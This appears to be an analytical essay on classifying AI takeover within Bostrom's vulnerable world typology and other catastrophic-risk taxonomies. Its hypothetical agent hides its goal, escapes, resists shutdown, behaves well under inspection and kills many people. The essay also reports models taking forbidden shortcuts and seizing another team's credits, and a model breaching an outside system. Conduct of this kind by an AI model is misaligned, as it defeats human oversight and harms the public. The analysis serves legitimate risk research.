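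The result depends heavily on the value of peace. If trade between humans and AIs raised the value of mutual peace from 3,000 to 6,000 each, neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent, and attacking would be the better choice only if the other side was more than 50 per cent likely to attack. This is why Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. They acknowledge that other models of the conflict are possible, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. So the matrix shows how a Type-2a incentive could arise, but its payoffs are assumptions.

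The essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that some kind of coexistence is much more likely than catastrophe, because species and human groups with conflicting goals have often coexisted. But Bostrom notes that European ships and weapons could count as a black ball for the indigenous populations of the Americas and Australia, and that superior technology probably helped *Homo sapiens* drive the Neanderthals extinct. These cases suggest that coexistence is less secure when one side becomes much more capable than the other.

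### Whether an AI has incentives in the same sense as a state

To check whether an incentive explains an action, one can swap the actor for another in the same position. In "safe first strike", replacing one normal leader with another makes little difference, because both would be tempted to strike. In the running case, an agent with a different hidden goal would still take over if instrumental convergence holds, but an agent that wants what its users want would not.

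The AI's incentive therefore depends on its goals conflicting with people's. A state's incentive also depends on conflicting goals. Bostrom says the "safe first strike" scenario would be far less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. In this respect, "incentive" means much the same for AIs and states.

Present-day models respond to incentives less fully than states do. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied one feature of their tasks at a time:

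- When the rules allowed the shortcut, making it useless for the task lowered its use by 7.6 percentage points.
- When the official route was open and the shortcut forbidden, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the official route no longer worked, they did so in 37 of 210.
- Telling models that success was critical made no difference.

The models evidently responded to whether the shortcut would help, which is more direct evidence for the incentive test than the security incidents provided. But they showed no sensitivity to the stakes, whereas a government would surely take more risks to prevent an invasion than to win a trade dispute. The models also differed in their behavior. When the official route was blocked in one task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The researchers found no direct evidence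 of strategic planning against users' interests, so these results don't show that current models have anything like the motive for a first strike.

AIs differ most clearly from states in the remedy. Effective global governance, Bostrom's remedy for Type-2a, would let states trust each other not to strike, and could also stop a company launching a dangerous AI. But after the launch, a world government would want to switch off a misaligned AI as much as any company would, so the AI would still have its reason to strike first. An agreement would have to be between people and the AI, and Salib and Goldstein doubt that a simple promise of peace would be credible, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue.

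The running case still meets the definition of Type-2a because the agent is powerful, can devastate civilization, and has an incentive to do so in the default condition. The definition doesn't require the powerful actor to exist before the technology does. But anyone who responds to the Type-2a label by proposing a treaty between states will have a remedy for the launch and not for the AI's own incentive.

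### Many agents that each do a little harm

Andrew Critch describes a different kind of AI disaster in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his "Production Web" story, companies adopt software that automates management, because companies without it fall behind. Soon the automated companies trade mostly with one another. Because they sell people goods at very low prices, a legal case against them is hard to make, and people come to depend on them too much to stop them. Eventually they use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

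Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves to keep up. It ends the same way each time. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out which steps. A group walking to a restaurant is an everyday example, since the rest keep going if one person wanders off, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. In the Production Web, competition keeps the process going.

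This scenario fits Type-2b well. Each company gains by automating, and although no single company's decision is disastrous, their combined effect is. This is true whether the actors are human managers or the AI systems that replace them. Critch argues that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems may not be enough to prevent this, and that people may also have to reduce the competitive pressure. This matches Bostrom's view that Type-2b problems require coordination.

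The running case doesn't fit Type-2b, even if a million copies of the agent each do a tiny part of the work. In "worse global warming", every driver would be better off if the other drivers stopped. But the copies of the agent are all working towards the same goal, and they would be less likely to reach it if some of them stopped.

### The words "recognizably human"

All of these classifications assume that the world is still in the semi-anarchic default condition, which includes a "recognizably human distribution of motives" across a large population of actors. Bostrom lists removing this feature as one of four possible ways to stabilize the world, by which he means changing people's preferences, for example by making them more altruistic. But a world in which most actors were AIs with strange goals would also lack this feature. It would no longer be in the default condition, so Type-1,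 Type-2a and Type-2b could not apply to it, however dangerous it was.

The vulnerable world hypothesis makes no prediction about a world of AI actors, so it doesn't imply that such a world is safe. Civilization could leave the default condition and still be devastated, and Bostrom counts the world as stabilized only if civilization leaves that condition in a way that prevents the catastrophe.

When the company in the running case launches its agent, the world still contains eight billion people with the usual range of motives, and one AI doesn't change that distribution. The Production Web is harder to classify, because AI systems may run most of the economy for years before the worst damage occurs. If there were 80 billion AI agents and eight billion people, the agents would make up ten of every eleven actors. But if the agents were copies of five models, and each model's copies acted as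 one, they would add only five actors. We therefore need a rule for counting copies to determine when the distribution of motives stops being recognizably human.

The policing feature of the default condition has a similar problem, because it refers to acts that nearly all of the population opposes. If AI agents count as part of the population, a takeover could have majority support.

An obvious repair is to delete "recognizably human" and require only a wide distribution of motives. This would bring many mixed populations of people and AIs back into the default condition. It wouldn't cover a world run by copies of a single agent, because their motives wouldn't vary widely.

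The deletion would also make the hypothesis predict devastation in more possible worlds, because more of them would count as being in the default condition. Bostrom's arguments don't support this broader prediction, since his estimates of how large the residual is, and of how small a saving would tempt half the world into a harmful act, are judgements about people. Among AIs, the share willing to destroy civilization could be zero or 100 per cent, depending on how developers trained them.

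It seems better to keep the wording and read the default condition as describing the world in which a technology first appears. The hypothesis then still covers the running case. It also covers the Production Web, because people are still in charge when the first management software goes on sale. It would not cover a technology that AIs invented after replacing people as the main actors.

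## How other risk classifications record AI that acts on its own

Bostrom's typology is one of many classifications of catastrophic risk. Researchers disagree about where an AI takeover belongs, mostly because they sort risks by different variables, such as who acts, what went wrong or how far the damage spreads. The running case shows these differences, because the same events get different labels under different classifications.

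### AI as one of the agents

*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) argues that researchers had studied dangerous technologies closely but neglected the agents who might use them. Torres defines an agent as any entity that can choose its own actions, whatever it is made of, and a tool as any technology an agent could use for its ends. A catastrophe requires both, so a peaceful species with many weapons that could wipe it out may be safer than a warlike species with only one.

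Torres then asks who would press a doomsday button if everyone had one, and lists five kinds of agent: superintelligence, individuals with idiosyncratic motives (such as school shooters), ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Torres notes that other researchers usually treat superintelligence as a technological risk, but argues that an AI system becomes "an agent in its own right" once it reaches human-level intelligence. Like a terrorist, it would still need tools such as nuclear weapons or an engineered pathogen.

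So the running case is an agential risk, and the AI is the agent. Torres also separates terror, which covers catastrophes that agents cause on purpose, from error, which covers accidents. Torres puts an AI that kills people because they are in its way under terror, alongside a malevolent one, so the running case belongs there too. It is an odd fit, though, because Torres says that anyone who wanted to cause human extinction would have to be suicidal and want everyone else to die. That is true of humans, but an AI could cause human extinction and survive it without wanting anyone dead. Torres mentions superintelligence again under error, because even a friendly one might destroy civilization with a single mistake.

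Later work on agential risk fits AI less well. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* sorts dangerous agents by whether they aim to kill much of humanity, destroy civilization, set off a global war or cause extinction. This classification would include a doomsday cult but not the agent in the running case, which is pursuing another goal and causes the deaths as a side effect.

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* builds on Torres's distinction between error and terror. It adds people who knowingly take a small risk of disaster for personal gain, and disasters that arise from the interaction of many agents, such as arms races. It then sorts the risks in a grid whose rows show how advanced the AI is, which indicates how much time people have to prepare. The columns show where the agency lies, which indicates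 whether to aim prevention at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself.

The running case moves down the rows as it unfolds. It passes through a "treacherous turn", when the AI rebels against its creators, and a "hidden AI" stage, when it has escaped onto the internet but can't yet take over. If it gains control of the whole world, it becomes a "singleton". Separating these stages is an advantage of the grid, because people could still hope to find and delete a hidden AI, but it would be too late once the AI had become a singleton.

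Turchin and Denkenberger's choice of column is more surprising. They put misaligned AI in the column for the relationship between humans and AI, and errors and bugs in the column for the AI's own agency. They argue that the blame for a misaligned AI would lie with AI safety researchers, or with an organization that had done too little safety research, but blame is different from agency. A better argument for their choice is that misalignment is a mismatch between an AI's goals and a human's. For example, an AI that cares only about making paperclips would be aligned with an owner who cared about nothing else.

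The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that others have described, records agency more directly. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They could code 1,480 of these by cause, giving each risk one value for each of three variables.

| Variable | Share of coded risks | Running case |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk | AI 42 per cent, human 38, other 21 | AI |
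| Intent: whether the outcome was expected | Intentional 35 per cent, unintentional 35, the rest unspecified | Intentional |
| Timing: when the risk occurs | After deployment 62 per cent, before it 13, both or unspecified 25 | After deployment |

Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The deaths in the running case therefore count as intentional if the agent foresaw them, even though it didn't want them. But the definition doesn't specify whose goal matters. The company was also pursuing a goal, and it didn't expect the deaths. Someone who classified the launch instead of the takeover would record the same case as "human" and "unintentional".

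Timing poses a similar problem, because the agent acquired its goal before deployment and killed people afterwards, but the repository allows only one value for timing. Risks that occur before deployment can also extend outside the laboratory. One of the models in Anthropic's security incidents was unreleased when it broke into an outside organization's system.

The 42 per cent figure shows how often the 74 documents describe AI as the cause of a risk, not how much AI-related harm AI causes. A document that divides its risks more finely counts for more. Slattery and colleagues haven't tested whether independent users would code new risks in the same way. They acknowledge that the choice between human and AI is a simplification, because many risks come from the interaction of the two. The "other" value covers both these cases and ambiguous ones, so a reader can't tell how many of the 21 per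 cent are mixed.

The repository's second taxonomy sorts risks by subject. It lists "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", alongside lack of robustness. The repository thus treats a misaligned AI both as something that makes decisions and as a system that has failed.

### AI takeover as an accident or a malfunction

Several influential schemes describe AI that acts on its own only as a failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts loss of control under malfunctions. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association for security professionals, that category also includes made-up information, flawed computer code and misleading medical advice.

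The running case is a malfunction from the company's point of view, since the company wanted useful work and got something else, although the agent plans extremely well. Making a system more capable often fixes ordinary malfunctions. For example, a chatbot that invents facts does less harm as it gets better at answering questions. But better planning makes an agent with a dangerous goal more harmful.

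*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) also classes misalignment as a malfunction, but separates it from what it calls pure malfunction. As an example of pure malfunction, it describes some early language models that, when asked about one rare string of characters, explained the word "distribute" instead, which served no goal. The distinction keeps misalignment in the malfunction category but solves most of the problem with putting it there, because it allows different remedies for a system that breaks and a system that works towards the wrong end.

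The malfunction label also covers only what the agent does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses people's growing reliance on AI in a separate section on human autonomy. It describes a study in which clinicians who had used AI for three months became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without it. It also mentions a more speculative argument that weaker decision-making skills could make people worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors. Weaker oversight would help the agent in the running case, but a reader who looked only under malfunctions wouldn't find this risk.

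People already commonly divided AI risks into "accident" and "misuse" when Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed adding a third perspective, "structure". They define accident risks as harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, a definition that covers the running case. Misuse requires a person who acts unethically. The structural perspective concerns how technology changes people's incentives and the surroundings in which they make decisions, and how those incentives in turn shape the technology.

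Their example is a fatal crash in 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. The car's vision system, which commentators first blamed, had detected the victim early enough for the car to brake. But engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. The crash therefore looked like an accident but had a structural cause. The same is true of an AI takeover that follows a race between developers, but a takeover that follows an honest mistake is simply an accident.

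The three perspectives differ in what would have to change to reduce the risk. For misuse, it is a malicious person's motives, incentives or access. For accidents, it is an engineer's patience, competence or caution. For structural risks, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the danger about the same, just as removing an avalanche's trigger would leave the slope as steep as before.

This works well until the AI is launched. After that, a more careful engineer would make little difference to a case already under way, and the AI's behaviour would have to change instead. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own reasoning, the AI should be on the list of agents. Its absence is understandable, since AI systems in 2019 could do little that resembled planning a takeover, and a typical accident was a self-driving car misreading the road.

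### Sorting by responsibility, stage or degree

Critch, who wrote the Production Web story, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell sort risks by accountability in *TASRA* (2023). They ask whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. They model the scheme on a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system could fail. Each question divides all the remaining cases, so every risk falls into a category.

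Critch and Russell classify a case as "diffusion of responsibility" if no single institution is mainly responsible, and they put the Production Web in this category. They classify other cases by what the technology's creators intended. The impact may be bigger or worse than the creators expected, or the creators may not have cared. The remaining types cover deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

In the running case, the takeover counts as a bigger-than-expected impact if the company expected its agent to have only a modest effect on the world. It counts as worse than expected if the company set out to transform the economy, and as "willful indifference" if the company ignored warnings because the product was profitable. The agent behaves identically in each version, so the coding records details about the company and nothing about the agent. Critch and Russell's examples of a bigger-than-expected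 impact include a collection of computer-generated hate speech that leaks onto the internet. The running case can fall into the same category, although a leaked file, unlike the agent, doesn't plan its escape or resist deletion.

That may be acceptable for a scheme about accountability, since courts and regulators deal with companies. Critch and Russell think a taxonomy is useful if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions, and that covering every case isn't enough. Sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number, for example, would cover every case but provide no insight. By their standard, their taxonomy is useful for risks from many interacting systems, but less useful for deciding what to do about one AI that has already escaped.

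Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* divides an extinction risk into three stages: how it starts causing damage, how it reaches the scale of a global catastrophe, and how it reaches everyone. The defences against these stages are prevention, response and resilience, respectively. In the running case, prevention fails when the company launches the agent, and response fails when people can't shut it down. Resilience may or may not fail, because the story specifies only that more than 15 per cent of people die, which is enough for Bostrom's threshold but far from extinction.

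This coding usefully separates stopping the launch from stopping the agent, but it doesn't record that the same agent works against people at every stage, which can raise the chance that all the layers fail. If each of the three layers stops nine threats in ten and they fail independently, one threat in a thousand gets past all three. But an AI that has planned its way past prevention is probably capable, and it can prepare for the later layers. If it gets past each of those half the time, its chance of getting past all three is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent, which is 25 times higher even though the first layer is just as strong.

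Stix and colleagues sort cases of lost control by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They place 12 scenarios from the literature on these two axes and divide the result into degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
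- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The running case falls between bounded and strict loss of control. People lose control permanently, which is too persistent for the bounded category, but most of them may survive, which would not be severe enough for the strict one. Stix and colleagues describe their boundaries as inexact and list cases where severity and persistence don't match as a subject for future research.

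Their "state of vulnerability", in which only a catalyst such as misalignment is missing, can arise when people give a system too much access, perhaps under competitive pressure, or when the AI gets around its limits. Both happen in the running case, since the company puts the agent to work and the agent then gathers money and computers. Unlike the accident label, this description covers the AI's contribution as well as the company's.

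### The results side by side

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where the running case goes | What the coding leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torres | The kind of agent, and whether it acts on purpose | Superintelligence, under terror | Why the company launched the AI |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | The AI's level, and where agency lies | Misaligned AI, moving through several levels | The AI as a cause separate from its makers |
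| Slattery and colleagues | Entity, intent and timing | AI, intentional, after deployment | The launch as a separate human decision |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | What would have to change to lower the risk | Accident, with a structural cause if there was a race | The AI's choices after the launch |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | How the harm arises | Malfunction | The fact that the agent's planning worked |
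| *TASRA* | Who is accountable, and what they intended | Bigger or worse than expected, or willful indifference | Whether the technology resisted control |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | The stage a catastrophe has reached | Past prevention and response | The fact that one agent opposes every layer |
| Stix and colleagues | Severity and persistence | Between bounded and strict loss of control | Whether anyone meant the harm |

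Only Torres and Slattery et al. straightforwardly name the AI as the party that acts. Torres gives superintelligence its own category, while Slattery et al. record whether a human or an AI caused each risk.

### A separate category or a separate variable

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* gives rogue AI its own category, listing autonomous misalignment as a pathway to catastrophe alongside harmful human use, organizational failure and competitive deployment. A separate category is easy to find and understand, and it makes clear that containing an AI is a different task from stopping a terrorist.

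Autonomous misalignment describes what the AI does, while competitive deployment describes why people released it, so a misaligned agent released in a race belongs to both categories. The paper allows for this overlap by saying that its pathways can interact, but a user who has to choose one will leave out either the AI's behavior or the reason for its release. A separate category can also hide similarities. An AI that attacks because it expects people to switch it off has much the same reason as a state that strikes first because it fears being attacked, but a "rogue AI" category separates the two cases.

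A variable avoids this because it changes one thing at a time. In the Production Web, for example, human managers might run the companies at first and software later. A variable for who acts would change from human to AI, and everything else, including the competition between companies, would stay the same. A category for rogue AI fits this story poorly, since no system in the story has to turn against its owner.

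But a variable needs a rule about which event to code. The running case contains both a launch by people and a takeover by an AI, and a single value can record only one of them. The simplest solution is to code the two events separately, though this makes the description longer.

Adding variables also quickly multiplies the number of combinations. The MIT repository's three variables, with three values each, allow 27, and the scheme doesn't indicate which deserve attention. Most of the cells in Turchin and Denkenberger's grid are empty. Critch and Russell's joke about prime numbers applies here too, since a variable is worth having only if its value affects what people should do. Whether a person or an AI acts seems to meet that condition, because the threat of prison might deter a person but would not deter an AI.

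Researchers can combine these remedies. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, starts with six named risks, such as sudden and gradual loss of control, and describes each on seven dimensions, including entity and intent. The risks are easy to discuss because they have names, and the shared dimensions make them easier to compare.

### Classifying harms and classifying conditions

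Bostrom's scheme can borrow only so much from the others, because most of them classify risks or harms, whereas Bostrom classifies conditions of the world. If 300 people each blew up a city with an easily made nuclear bomb, the world would have suffered 300 harms but have only one vulnerability. Coding each attack as human and intentional would be correct, but it would leave out the important fact that anyone could build the bomb. A freak accident, on the other hand, could have a complete entry in the MIT repository without showing that the world was vulnerable. Slattery and colleagues don't record how likely or severe a risk is, and Bostrom's definitions depend on both.

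The structural perspective is closer to Bostrom's approach. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss how AI might make nuclear submarines and missiles easier to find, which could push even defensive states towards escalation. This is very similar to Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, and it describes the conditions that make a disaster more likely rather than any particular disaster.

The state of vulnerability is even closer to the vulnerable world hypothesis, since it exists before anything has gone wrong. However, it depends on what a particular AI system can do and reach, not on how well states police their citizens or cooperate with one another. It also covers much smaller disasters. Stix and colleagues separate deviation from bounded loss of control at the level of economic damage that American agencies use to identify national-level events, which is far below the hypothesis's benchmark of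 half of world GDP.

A variable for who acts could still be useful in a classification of conditions. Slattery and colleagues ask whose decision or action causes a given risk, but for a vulnerability the question would have to be who would cause the devastation if the technology existed and the default condition continued. Bostrom's estimates of how common certain motives are cover only people, and neither a count of published risks nor a database of past incidents can show what goals future AI agents will have.

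## Choosing between stretching the four types and adding a fifth

There are at least four ways to fit an AI takeover into Bostrom's scheme. One could widen Type-0 to include known risks, count AIs as actors, add a fifth type for technology that pursues its own goals, or keep the four types and record separately who or what acts.

Nobody seems to have proposed a fifth type. Ćirković describes his two proposals as additions to Bostrom's policy framework, and neither changes the typology. The reference page *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* doesn't mention a further type. The closest thing is the "state of vulnerability" in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, but it describes what an AI system can do and reach and doesn't add to Bostrom's list. The definitions tested here are therefore new, and someone else might word them better.

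### What a good answer has to do

Bostrom's choices suggest some standards for a typology, though he doesn't state them. He adds Type-0 because people could also devastate civilization by accident, which suggests that he wants the typology to cover every case. He limits Type-0 to bad luck, which keeps it distinct from Type-2a. He also imagines rulers who kill most of their own populations to stay in power, and he treats this as a special case of Type-2a rather than a new type.

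These choices fit four standards:

- Every case has a place.
- Types don't overlap needlessly. A case with two causes can reasonably belong to two types, but one cause shouldn't have two names.
- Each type names a distinct cause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* gives a practical reason for this, which is that paths to disaster with different causes may need different safeguards.
- A new type brings some gain, by explaining something about the devastation that the existing types leave out.

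The standards pull against each other. A type called "other" would give every case a place, for example, but it wouldn't name a cause.

### Five cases to test

- The running case. A company's agent has a hidden goal, escapes, and causes the deaths of more than 15 per cent of people.
- Deliberate release. A terrorist sets an AI agent loose, and many other people could do the same. Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control* describes a paper in which a bad actor gives an AI the goal of "self-preservation". The culprits could be terrorists or people who sympathize with AI.
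- Slow displacement. Many AIs, each doing roughly what its owner wants, take over the economy until people can no longer get what they need. The Production Web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is an example.
- An engineered pandemic. A small team makes a virus and releases it. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines one that spreads as fast as measles, is as lethal as Ebola and can pass between people without symptoms, as Covid does.
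- Self-replicating nanomachines. A company sells microscopic machines that clean up oil spills and build copies of themselves from the oil. After ordinary testing, nobody has noticed that they can also use living things as raw material.

For slow displacement, the test case also assumes that more than 15 per cent of people eventually die. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* points out that people could permanently lose their influence over civilization while staying alive and even prosperous. Bostrom sets his threshold in deaths and lost output, so it isn't clear that this loss of influence alone would be as bad, although his stricter version of the hypothesis might cover it.

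### What pursuing a goal adds

The virus and the nanomachines are useful comparisons because they spread without pursuing anything. In an example of Drexler's, each machine takes 1,000 seconds to build a copy of itself, so the number of machines doubles 36 times in ten hours and one machine becomes about 69 billion. An AI agent that copies itself onto other computers is dangerous partly because its copies can multiply in the same way, but this kind of growth doesn't require a goal.

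Having a goal matters when people try to stop the spread. A virus can get past a vaccine only through random mutation and natural selection. Suppose it needs three mutations at once, having only one or two gives it no advantage, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any new copy. All three then appear together in one copy out of 10¹⁸ on average, so the chance of getting them in any of a trillion new copies is about one in a million. An agent facing a similar obstacle could work out which three changes it needed and make them together.

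Nielsen makes a related point in his 2023 notes. Billions of years of random exploration would cover only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules, but an adversary who understood water well could search directly for a dangerous one.

Concealment differs in a similar way. A virus that spreads without symptoms is hard to find, but it doesn't become harder to find when inspectors arrive. An agent could behave well during an inspection and go back to its plan afterwards. Unlike a virus, it could also bargain, by offering to stop in exchange for something or by threatening to do worse.

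According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), today's AI systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Axios reports that AI would first have to improve greatly at planning far ahead on its own, concealing what it does, escaping monitoring, getting into real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. Most of these abilities involve anticipating what people will do, so a more infectious virus or a faster nanomachine still wouldn't have them.

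### Widening Type-0

The smallest change to Bostrom's wording would be to drop the requirement that the risk is hidden:

*Widened Type-0 vulnerability: There is some technology that carries a risk, hidden or known, such that the default outcome when people discover it is civilizational devastation that no person intended.*

The running case fits this definition whether or not the company knew about the risk, and the nanomachines fit it too. The pandemic and the deliberate release don't fit, because in both somebody wanted mass destruction.

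"Worse global warming" also fits the widened type, because drivers and factory owners may know about the risk but don't intend the devastation. The widened type therefore includes all of Type-2b, along with races in which developers knowingly take a risk because they fear a rival. It no longer separates disasters that better coordination would have prevented from those it wouldn't have.

One could solve this by keeping Bostrom's condition that coordinated actors would have gone ahead anyway. The change would then be modest and reasonable. Type-0 would also cover a coordinated world that knowingly accepted a risk above 50%, and most other cases would stay where they are. But a takeover that followed a race would go back to Type-2a, and one that followed an honest mistake would still share a label with the nanomachines. So this may be a good repair to Type-0, but it doesn't help classify AI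 agents.

### Counting AIs as actors

Another option is to leave the four definitions alone and define the word they rely on:

*An actor is a person, organization, state or AI system whose choices help to explain what happens, whose motives one can compare with those of others, and which responds to changes in what its actions would achieve.*

This works well for most of the test cases. The takeover in the running case is Type-2a if the agent has an incentive that would move most agents in its position. Slow displacement is Type-2b whether people or AIs manage the companies. The pandemic stays in Type-1 and the nanomachines in Type-0, since neither a virus nor a nanomachine meets the definition of an actor. Deliberate release has two causes, so it gets two labels, Type-1 for the terrorist and Type-2a for the agent.

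The difficulty is that AIs can combine power and motives in a way that Bostrom's types don't cover. Setting Type-0 aside, his types fit into a grid:

| | The harm follows from incentives that would move most actors | The harm requires unusual motives |
|---|---|---|
| A few actors could devastate civilization | Type-2a | No type |
| A great many actors could do harm | Type-2b | Type-1 |

The empty cell doesn't matter much if all the actors are human. If the leader of each of the nine nuclear-armed states had a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to destroy civilization, the chance that at least one of them did would be about one in 111,000.

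The chance that an agent wants human extinction for its own sake could be far higher for AIs than for humans, because it depends on how developers train them. If a quarter of very capable AI agents came out of training wanting this, the chance that at least one of ten independently trained agents wanted it would be about 94 per cent. Such agents would be few and powerful, and ordinary incentives would not explain their actions.

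Misaligned AI agents may not fit Type-1, because Bostrom says the problem there comes from destructive capability spreading very widely, and in their case it needn't have spread at all. The argument for putting them there is that he also describes "easy nukes" as an overlap between the apocalyptic residual and the people who have the means to destroy, and that overlap could include such agents.

The running case might also belong in the empty cell. If instrumental convergence holds, as Carlsmith finds plausible, the agent's incentive is ordinary for an AI, and the case is Type-2a. If Thorstad is right that most agents wouldn't pursue power so far, this agent's peculiar goal mostly explains its behavior, and the case has no type. Whether every case fits a type once AIs count as actors therefore depends on the unsettled argument about instrumental convergence.

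### Adding a fifth type

A new type could cover that cell and the running case together. Bostrom's numbers go up to 2, so its natural name is Type-3:

*Type-3 vulnerability: There is some technology that, once people build it, pursues ends of its own, and in the semi-anarchic default condition this pursuit makes civilizational devastation extremely likely.*

The simpler wording "a technology that pursues devastating ends" would exclude the running example, because the agent's goal there might be as harmless as getting more visitors to a website, with the deaths as a side effect.

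Type-3 correctly excludes the virus and the nanomachines, which have no goals. Slow displacement stays in Type-2b as long as the AIs are pursuing their owners' goals. Type-3 includes both the agent whose goal is extinction and the agent whose goal is website traffic, so it doesn't depend on who is right about instrumental convergence.

The weakness of adding a fifth type, Type-3, is that it overlaps with the existing four. People have to build and release the technology before it can pursue anything, and the existing types already classify their reasons for doing so. If they made an honest mistake, the case is also Type-0. If they were racing a rival, it is also Type-2a, and if a terrorist released the agent, it is also Type-1. A case would be Type-3 alone only if the launch fit none of the existing types, as with the knowing gamble.

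A rule that Type-3 always takes priority would remove the overlap but lose information. A takeover after a race between developers and a takeover after an honest mistake would get the same label, even though better coordination could have prevented only the first.

### Keeping four types and recording who acts

The remaining option separates the two questions that Type-3 runs together:

*Classify a vulnerability under the four existing types by why people would release or use the technology. Then record what would carry out the devastation: people, AI agents, both, or a process with no goal.*

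The table shows all four options applied to the test cases, assuming that the running case follows a race between developers and that instrumental convergence holds.

| Case | Widened Type-0 | AIs count as actors | Fifth type added | Four types and a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running case | Type-0 and Type-2a | Type-2a, for both launch and takeover | Type-2a and Type-3 | Type-2a, AI agent |
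| Deliberate release | Type-1 | Type-1 and Type-2a | Type-1 and Type-3 | Type-1, AI agent |
| Slow displacement | Type-0 and Type-2b | Type-2b | Type-2b | Type-2b, people and AI agents |
| Engineered pandemic | Type-1 | Type-1 | Type-1 | Type-1, no goal |
| Nanomachines | Type-0 | Type-0 | Type-0 | Type-0, no goal |

The separate record does best here. Each case gets a single type, and the record distinguishes cases of the same type that would unfold differently. For example, a terrorist releasing a virus and a terrorist releasing an AI agent are both Type-1 cases, but only the agent can hide from inspectors or negotiate. The extra entry is somewhat useful because that difference affects what could stop the devastation.

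This option still needs the broad definition of an actor to decide whether an AI system is acting or merely malfunctioning, but the answer doesn't change the type of vulnerability.

The record also leaves out why an agent acts, so an agent seeking extinction and one seeking website traffic get the same entry. One could add the agent's motive, but nobody knows yet how common different motives will be among capable AIs. The knowing gamble still doesn't fit neatly anywhere. And if AIs one day invent and release technologies themselves, asking why people released them will no longer make sense.

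### The case for leaving the scheme alone

Nielsen calls a takeover by rogue superintelligence the most discussed instance of the vulnerable world hypothesis. But he thinks the power such machines confer matters much more than who uses it, so on his view, recording whether an AI pursues its own goals would draw attention to the wrong thing.

Nielsen thinks the attention given to AI takeover has already done harm in two ways. People who can't believe that machines will escape human control may dismiss the wider danger along with the takeover story. Others accept the story and work on alignment, trying to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, which also makes AI easier to sell. His example is training with human feedback, which made ChatGPT far more polite than earlier chatbots. This contributed to ChatGPT's success, which helped start a race to build superintelligence.

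He also argues that alignment doesn't remove the power AI gives people to do harm. Some AI systems might refuse to help a doomsday cult design a virus, but people can build or adapt others that won't. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that modifying an openly available model to give much more help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars.

This is a serious argument about where the danger comes from, but applied to classification, it would also merge two types that Bostrom keeps separate. "Easy nukes" and "safe first strike" both depend on the power of nuclear explosions, and Bostrom separates them because different actors would use that power for different reasons. If the classification can depend on whether a terrorist or a government has the bomb, it can also depend on whether a person or an AI has the power of a superintelligence.

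Nielsen's worry about attention counts more against a fifth type than against a separate record. A fifth type, Type-3, would put AI takeover in its own category, which a sceptic could dismiss as a whole. With a separate record, an AI-designed virus would still be a Type-1 vulnerability, whatever the sceptic thinks about rogue machines.

Calling a takeover an instance of the hypothesis also doesn't settle which type it is. The hypothesis concerns any set of capabilities that makes devastation extremely likely, and its definition doesn't mention the types, so a case could support the hypothesis without fitting any of them. Nielsen's paraphrase is narrower. He asks whether some cheap technology, easy to make and use, could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of people. This is close to Type-1, and the running case fits it poorly as long as only a few companies can afford to build such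 an agent.

Another objection is that a catastrophe doesn't require AI agency. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) assumes that AI agents will become common but that none will have an insatiable goal that leads it to conquer the world. He also assumes that no single actor will dominate and that change will be slow enough for people to follow. He argues that an existential catastrophe is still plausible enough to be worth investigating.

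In his model, AI causes several kinds of harm at once, including cyberattacks, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons, accidents and unemployment. These make one another worse, so the total damage is much greater than the sum of their separate effects. For example, disinformation and cyberattacks might each do 10 units of damage alone but 50 together.

The agency could also come from people. A small group might choose the targets, make the plan and keep it secret, and use a highly capable AI with no goals of its own to do the technical work. If they succeeded, everyone else could end up as badly off as after an AI takeover.

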